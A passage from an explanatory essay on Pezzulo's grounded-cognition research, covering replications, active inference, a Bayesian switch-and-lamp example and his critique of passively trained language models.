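| The leg area is part of the word's meaning | Faster recognition | Poorer understanding |
| Separate meaning, with links only to the leg area | No change | No change |
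| Separate meaning, with links in both directions | Faster recognition | Slightly slower recognition at most |

The stimulation experiment counts against the second design but doesn't distinguish the first from the third. Removing the leg area can, provided the modeller makes numerical predictions. If the meaning of "kick" also includes the sight and sound of kicking, losing the leg area might do little damage even in a fully grounded system. We can't work out how little from a verbal description, so a running model would be useful here.

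Neither Pezzulo and his co-authors nor the modellers who followed them appear to have built such a set and tested it against the same human data. Pezzulo and colleagues cite one model that deals with part of the problem. Fabian Chersi and colleagues (2010) simulated how language and action interact over time, and their model predicts when reading about an action should speed up or slow down a movement. But it models only timing and does not compare grounded with amodal concepts.

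### Which effects survived

Meanwhile, some of the human findings came into doubt. In 2002 Arthur Glenberg and Michael Kaschak had reported the action-sentence compatibility effect. People judged whether sentences made sense by moving a hand towards or away from the body, and they were faster when the movement matched the direction of the action in the sentence. For example, moving the hand towards yourself should be easier after reading that someone gave you a pen. *Computational Grounded Cognition* cited this effect as a sign that language processing might be grounded in action.

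Richard Morey and colleagues (2022) repeated one version of the experiment in 18 laboratories, following a preregistered plan. None of the laboratories found a reliable effect, and the combined estimate was essentially zero. Glenberg and Kaschak were both on the team, so it is hard to blame the failure on a misunderstanding of the original. The result removes one of the most popular reasons for believing in grounded concepts, but it does not favour amodal ones, since Mahon and Caramazza could have explained the effect too.

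One of Fischer's own findings also failed to replicate. In 2003 he and three colleagues reported that merely seeing a small number shifts attention to the left and seeing a large one shifts it to the right, so that people detect targets faster on that side. Lincoln Colling and colleagues (2020) tested 1,105 people in 17 laboratories and found tiny effects that went in the predicted direction only half the time. Participants' finger-counting habits made no substantial difference. Werner and colleagues had treated these attention shifts as established when they designed their arm-movement studies, so the failure weakens their reasoning but not their data.

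The evidence for the basic SNARC effect (faster responses to small numbers with the left hand and to large ones with the right) is much stronger. Researchers have found it repeatedly, including in the recent online experiments by Roth and colleagues. But its reliability doesn't show that the body is involved. Robert Proctor and Yang Seok Cho suggested in 2006 that people code both numbers and responses as positive or negative, and respond faster when the two match. "Large" and "right" would both be positive, and these codes could be entirely abstract.

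### People who cannot make the movement

Studies of people who cannot make a particular movement come closest to the removal test. Vannuscorps and Caramazza (2016) studied people born with missing or severely shortened arms, who could not use their own motor programs to simulate ordinary arm and hand movements. Across eight experiments, these participants perceived, predicted, understood and remembered other people's arm actions as efficiently as a comparison group, with some variation between individuals.

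This is strong evidence against the idea that understanding an action requires a motor program for it. It is weaker evidence against Barsalou's theory, in which a concept also draws on sight and other senses, because these people had watched arm movements all their lives.

Parkinson's disease provides some evidence on the other side. Véronique Boulenger and colleagues (2008) tested whether flashing a word too briefly to notice would help patients recognise the same word a moment later. Without their medication, patients got almost no benefit for action verbs but a normal benefit for concrete nouns. The benefit for verbs returned when they took their medication. So a disorder of movement can selectively affect how people process words for movement. But the third design in the table also allows for slower recognition, and Parkinson's disease affects more of the brain than the motor system.

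Together, these findings make it quite likely that the motor system contributes to understanding some words, but unlikely that it is necessary.

### Can the theory still fail?

When expected bodily effects fail to appear, grounded theorists reply that these effects depend on context. In *Are Automatic Conceptual Cores the Gold Standard of Semantic Processing?* (2015), Lauren Lebois, Christine Wilson-Mendenhall and Barsalou argued that no feature of a word's meaning becomes active every time someone reads the word. On their account, reading "sky" should speed up an upward response only when something in the task makes height relevant. They reported three experiments in which such effects appeared in some contexts but not in others. In 2020 Barsalou suggested that ideas from grounded cognition might also help explain psychology's wider problems with replication.

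Situatedness was already one of the three layers of the 2011 proposal, and Lebois and colleagues made their argument seven years before the 18-laboratory study, so this explanation is not just an excuse made up after the failures. Lebois and colleagues also showed how to test it, by changing what the task makes relevant and checking whether the effect changes accordingly.

The reply is much weaker for the action-sentence effect. The sentences described movements towards or away from the reader, and the reader answered by moving towards or away. If that context doesn't make direction relevant, grounded theorists need to say which context would before anyone collects the data. They also need to predict the direction of the effect. Stimulating motor cortex sped up responses to matching words, but in other experiments a matching action interfered. Ernest admitted in 2011 that nobody had a specific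 model of when to expect help and when to expect interference. Without such a model, grounded theorists can fit faster responses, slower responses or no difference to their theory.

Amodal theories can accommodate context-dependent results about as easily as grounded theories can. Activity that spreads from an abstract concept may also depend on the task, and if it can spread in both directions, few reaction-time results could count against an amodal theory. Context-dependence therefore does not favour either side.

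The bolder claim in *Computational Grounded Cognition*, that emotional states are necessary for categorising emotions, is easier to test. Vannuscorps, Andres and Caramazza (2020) studied people whose faces had been paralysed since birth to test a related idea, that recognising a facial expression requires covertly imitating it. Some participants recognised expressions as efficiently as other people. This is evidence against the need for facial imitation, but because they could still feel emotions, the experiment didn't test whether feeling an emotion is necessary for categorising it.

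## How did this work lead to Pezzulo's criticism of generative AI, and does the criticism hold?

Since 2023 Pezzulo has argued that chatbots and similar systems lack the basis for genuine understanding because they learn from data that people collected. This argument comes mostly from his work on how animals use prediction to control their actions. It depends little on whether the motor system helps people understand the word "kick".

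### From acting to imagining

In 2007 Pezzulo and his colleague Cristiano Castelfranchi described what they called the symbol detachment problem, which is how a thought can detach from the present situation and still be about something. Harnad had asked how symbols get connected to the world. Pezzulo and Castelfranchi thought this connection was fairly easy to explain for an animal chasing prey, since the animal's internal states are in constant contact with the prey. But people also think about things that aren't there, such as a bridge that nobody has built yet.

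They answered that prediction was first used to guide action. An animal that predicts where its prey will be can catch it. If it can also make these predictions without moving, it can simulate several actions and compare them before choosing one. In 2009 they proposed that thinking consists essentially of controlling such simulations. The agent in the 2006 insect simulation used its forward models only to guide action as it moved and never ran them offline.

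Pezzulo, D'Amato and colleagues (2023), in *Neural representation in active inference*, returned to the problem with an example about food. The insula, a brain region, responds to the sight of food cues only when an animal is hungry. This response can guide eating, but the animal can't use it to think about food after a meal. Once the brain can produce the response by itself, animals can plan for absent food, and people can talk about it. Pezzulo and his co-authors admit that much of this is speculative, and that a step called "detachment" is hard to reconcile with gradual evolution. If they are right, though, a system that starts with words has skipped the stage that gave the words their meaning.

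The 2011 and 2013 papers added an objection to models that learn features from passive input. Their evidence was a 1963 experiment by Held and Hein, which *Computational Grounded Cognition* mentions in one sentence. Held and Hein raised kittens in darkness and put them in pairs inside a striped cylinder for three hours a day. One kitten walked around in a harness. The other sat in a small gondola, which a mechanical linkage moved whenever the first kitten moved. Both saw much the same things, but only the walking kitten controlled what it saw.

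After an average of about 30 hours of this, the walking kittens reached out a paw when someone lowered them towards a surface. They also blinked at approaching objects and avoided the deep side of a "visual cliff", a sheet of glass over a drop. The passengers did none of this reliably, but they caught up after two days of moving freely in the light.

The experiment shows that kittens must move to learn how to guide their movements by sight. But all three tests measured movements, so the passengers may have seen well without knowing how to respond to what they saw. Richard Walk later reported that restrained kittens could learn to avoid the cliff if they had something interesting to watch, such as toy cars, so boredom may explain part of the original result.

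### Active inference

By the 2020s Pezzulo was working on active inference, a theory of perception and action developed largely by the neuroscientist Karl Friston. *Active inference as a theory of sentient behavior* (Pezzulo, Parr and Friston, 2024) starts from the fact that organisms can survive only in certain states. Being out of water is a surprising state for a fish, in the technical sense that a living fish is very unlikely to be in it. To avoid such states, the fish needs a generative model of how hidden states of the world produce what it senses.

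Call the hidden state x and the observation y. If x is whether there is an apple in front of you, y might be the image on your retina. The model, P(x, y), gives a probability to every combination of the two. You can use it in one direction to predict the image from the apple, and in the other to infer the apple from the image. Exact inference is usually too difficult, so the organism holds an approximate belief, Q(x), and tries to keep a quantity called variational free energy low:

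F = D_KL[Q(x) ‖ P(x | y)] − ln P(y)

The first term is a divergence, which measures how far the organism's belief is from P(x | y), the belief it would hold if it reasoned perfectly from what it observed. The divergence is zero when the two are the same and positive otherwise. The second term, −ln P(y), is the surprise. P(y) is the probability of the observation under the model, so the surprise is large when the observation is unlikely. Because the divergence is never negative, F is never smaller than the surprise, and an organism that keeps F low also keeps its surprise low.

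Perception reduces the divergence by changing the belief, and action reduces the surprise by changing what the organism observes. Pezzulo, D'Amato and colleagues illustrate this with a program that controls a simulated finger. The finger points upwards, but the program's model predicts a horizontal position. If the program can move the finger, it does so until the prediction comes true. If it can't, its belief settles halfway between the real angle and the preferred one. Preferences are a kind of prediction in this theory. A person's model predicts a body temperature of about 37°C, and the person finds shade to keep it there.

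Training a language model also reduces −ln P(y), where y is the next piece of text, but only by changing the model, because the model's predictions don't affect the text.

### The case against passive AI

In *Generating meaning*, Pezzulo, Parr and colleagues (2024) based their criticism on this difference. An organism uses its model to control the interactions that keep it alive, so the model must capture the effects of the organism's actions. Each action also tests the model, because the world may not respond as predicted. Generative AI systems learn without making such tests, which Pezzulo and his colleagues consider essential to genuine understanding.

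The second part of the argument is that an organism has something at stake. Pezzulo, Parr and Friston (2025) explain in *Shared worlds, shared minds* that animals learn what matters to them by sensing their own bodily states. What animals learn about the world therefore includes what is good or bad for them. A language model in training can't choose what to read or ignore, and it has no needs that would make one text more important than another.

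The 2025 paper describes three routes to AI that can act in the physical world: more passive training, learning through interaction with the world, and learning through interaction with both the world and people. Pezzulo, Parr and Friston accept that the first route might work, since a large and varied enough dataset could contain every contingency that matters, but they suspect that relying on human data limits what AI can achieve. The second route might overcome that limit, but it would take more time and energy and lead to strategies that people can't follow or oversee. They think the third route offers the most hope for values shared between people and AI, though they say it is still largely unexplored.

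In July 2026, Pezzulo, Nuzzi and colleagues gave the criticism a new form in *Grounded world models in biological organisms and future embodied AI*. They define training as passive when someone other than the learner selects the data, but they object mainly to the order of learning. Engineers often build a robot's controller on top of a language model and add sight and movement afterwards, whereas children learn to see and move before they learn language.

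Much of their evidence concerns brain systems that first controlled action and later took on more abstract work. For example, cells in and around the hippocampus track an animal's location. When people reasoned about how competent and popular fictional characters were, brain scans showed a similar pattern of activity in the same region, as if the people were moving around a map with competence and popularity as its two dimensions.

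This evidence suggests that the brain reuses its navigation system for thought. It also complicates the argument about learning, because some of the relevant activity appears before an animal has navigated anywhere, so part of the map seems to come from evolution. A learner can apparently get useful structure from something other than its own actions, and text might be another such source. Pezzulo and Nuzzi allow for this possibility, writing that it is unclear whether passive training will run into fundamental limits.

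### A switch and a lamp

A small example shows what acting can add. Suppose you have watched many hours of video of a room where the lamp is on whenever the switch is down. The switch may control the lamp, or a hidden timer may operate both. The two hypotheses fit the video equally well, so you give each a probability of 0.5, and more video of the same kind will never change that.

Now you go into the room and press the switch. If the switch controls the lamp, pressing it lights the lamp with probability 0.9 (the bulb may be faulty). If the timer does, the probability is 0.1, because the timer might happen to come on at that moment. The lamp lights. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the switch controls it is now

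(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9

A second successful press would raise it to almost 0.99. If the lamp had stayed dark after the first press, you would have been equally confident in the timer, so the press was informative either way. This was because the timer had no influence on your decision to press. In active inference, planning includes scoring possible actions partly on how much the organism expects to learn from them.

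However, text, including repair manuals, recipes and laboratory reports, describes a vast number of other people's experiments. Suppose that instead of pressing the switch yourself, you read a note by a visitor who pressed it and reports that the lamp came on. If you think such notes are right nine times out of ten, your belief rises to 0.82, which is most of the way to 0.9.

Passive learners can even learn how to experiment. Andrew Lampinen and colleagues (2023) trained artificial agents only to imitate an expert's recorded experiments. Once allowed to act, the agents could run their own experiments to work out causal relationships that were not in their training data.

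So readers do have a disadvantage, but it is narrower than *Generating meaning* suggests. They depend on the writer's honesty and can't choose which experiment comes next. If nobody has written about this lamp, they can't learn how it works until they can press the switch themselves.

### What carried over from the early papers

Pezzulo's criticism of generative AI has a different target from the 2011 and 2013 papers, which criticized amodal symbols and models of isolated abilities years before chatbots were trained on much of the internet. The 2013 paper even supported generative models as a way of learning from the senses, and it already cited Friston.

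Pezzulo kept his earlier emphasis on action, prediction and bodily needs, and his dislike of a central reasoner with senses and muscles attached. A robot with a language model between its sensors and motors looks a lot like the old "cognitive sandwich". But he no longer seems to think that the format of the representations is enough for grounding. A network trained on video learns from data closer to sight than text is, but it is still passive by his definition.

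The 2026 paper cites both the symbol detachment paper and *Generating meaning*, so it explicitly draws on them. The 2026 paper and *Shared worlds, shared minds* both cite Barsalou, but neither cites the 2011 or 2013 paper, so their connection to those two papers is in the ideas they share.

### Closing the loop

Some researchers who use active inference think language models are closer to organisms than Pezzulo allows. Kulveit concluded in *Bridging Predictive Minds* (2023) that these models lack a tight feedback loop between acting and perceiving the results, but otherwise fit active inference. A fuller version of the paper, *Predictive Minds* (2023), applies this to chatbots' confident false statements. On this account, human perception is also a kind of hallucination, but one that prediction errors constantly correct. A brain that had to predict words without context would find fantasy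 worlds as real as current affairs. The false statements would then result from the model's situation, not from the kind of mechanism it is.

Kulveit expected that the loop might close, and it largely has. Language models now work as agents that search for information, run programs and read the results. An agent that suspects a line of code is causing a bug can change the line and see what happens, which is the same as pressing the switch.

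Using feedback is still different from learning from it. When an agent reads an error message, the information usually lasts only as long as the task, and the network stays the same. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks during training and the results change the network, so this phase isn't passive in Pezzulo's sense. Pezzulo and colleagues recognise that an interactive stage may follow the passive one, but reply that it is typically much shorter. That makes the criticism a matter of degree, and they don't say how much interaction would be enough.

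### Performance

*Shared worlds, shared minds* argues that an AI system without the ability to experiment "cannot exceed the bounds of its training data". The 2011 paper was more pessimistic about AI in general, and said that AI had had "little success" with symbolic operations.

That remark is now badly out of date. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in *The Mathocalypse* that OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture on 6 October 2026. The conjecture had long been a central open problem in theoretical computer science. The proof implies that for many optimisation problems, even slightly beating the standard approximations is NP-hard. This means it is at least as hard as every problem in a large class that includes many with no known efficient method. OpenAI also released a version for the proof checker Lean. According to Aaronson, Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity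 theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, considers the proof's construction completely new.

So a system can do outstanding symbolic reasoning without a body, hunger or a childhood. Pezzulo and colleagues say that grounded world models are the foundation of advanced mathematical reasoning in living organisms. That may be true of people, but mathematical reasoning evidently doesn't require such models.

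The Unique Games proof is less damaging to the claim about experiments. Leading laboratories train their models partly by rewarding them for solving problems, and mathematics suits this method because a computer can check the answers. Learners may therefore need to test their ideas, as Pezzulo argues, without needing a body to do so. Robots are a harder case because they have to deal with friction, wear and delays, which a proof checker doesn't simulate.

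In *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence*, Pezzulo and Levin (2026) offer a standard that is fairer to machines. They start from a definition attributed to William James, in which intelligence is "a fixed goal with variable means of achieving it". For example, a tadpole with an eye transplanted to its tail can still learn from what it sees with that eye. A system that finds a new route to a proof also does well by this definition. Pezzulo and Levin add that organisms can set themselves new goals and find new problems, which is a more demanding standard than solving problems that people supply.

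### Human-like concepts

A model could do all this and still have concepts quite unlike ours. Qihui Xu and colleagues (2025) compared language models' ratings of 4,442 words with ratings by 829 people in one dataset and 3,500 in another. The ratings covered features such as how pleasant a word's meaning is, how strongly people experience it by smell or touch, and how much they use their hands or feet in dealing with it. Models agreed with people most on features unrelated to the senses or movement, less on sensory features, and least on movement. Models that had also learned from images came closer to people on visual features.

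A grounded theorist would predict roughly this result, and it is the best evidence for Pezzulo's side on this point. But the models were from the GPT-4 generation or earlier, and the gap for movement might exist partly because people seldom write down which limb they are using.

Other results show that text contains more information about the senses than one might expect. Raja Marjieh and colleagues (2024) gave language models only descriptions or codes for colours, tones, tastes and other stimuli, and asked them to judge how similar pairs of them were. The judgements correlated with human ones in all six domains tested, and the researchers could reconstruct the colour wheel from the models' answers. GPT-4, which had also trained on images, was not consistently better on the visual tasks. Changde Du and colleagues (2025) collected 4.7 million odd-one-out judgements about 1,854 objects from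 a language model and a model that also handles images. They found 66 dimensions underlying these judgements. People could interpret most of the dimensions, which grouped objects much as people do.

The two sets of findings are compatible. Similarity judgements depend on how things relate to one another, and language preserves many of those relations. Xu's ratings measure more directly what it is like for a person to deal with a thing. Neither kind of study isolates the effect of action, however, because a model that improves after being trained on photographs has another kind of sensory input but still learns passively.

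### Meaning

The claim about understanding is the hardest to test, and people use the word in several ways. Chen, Grimm and colleagues, in *Machine understanding*, note that evidence about what machines understand also bears on claims about their intelligence and safety. If understanding means being able to explain, predict and solve new problems, current systems understand a good deal. For Pezzulo and his co-authors, the content must also matter to the system itself.

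*The Problem of Meaning* (2022) considers whether active inference could supply this. It argues that the drive to minimise expected free energy, the quantity used in planning, could give an artificial agent a norm of its own. The world would then be meaningful to the agent and not only to its users. But it also raises the objection that such a program might only be a model of an autonomous agent, just as a model of intelligence may lack intelligence. Real autonomy might require a material body.

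Pezzulo's own early work has the same problem. The insect-chasing agent's hunger and fear were only programmed, and nothing would have happened to it if it had never caught an insect. If drives of that kind are enough for understanding, the rewards used in training a language model might be enough too. Otherwise, few of the robots in the grounded cognition program understood anything either.

A robot that had to find its own electricity would have more at stake. Its builders could test whether it learned anything different about batteries from an identical robot that had the same experiences but ran on mains power. If the two behaved alike in every test, engineers would have no reason to build such stakes into their machines, though the stakes might still matter to a philosopher.
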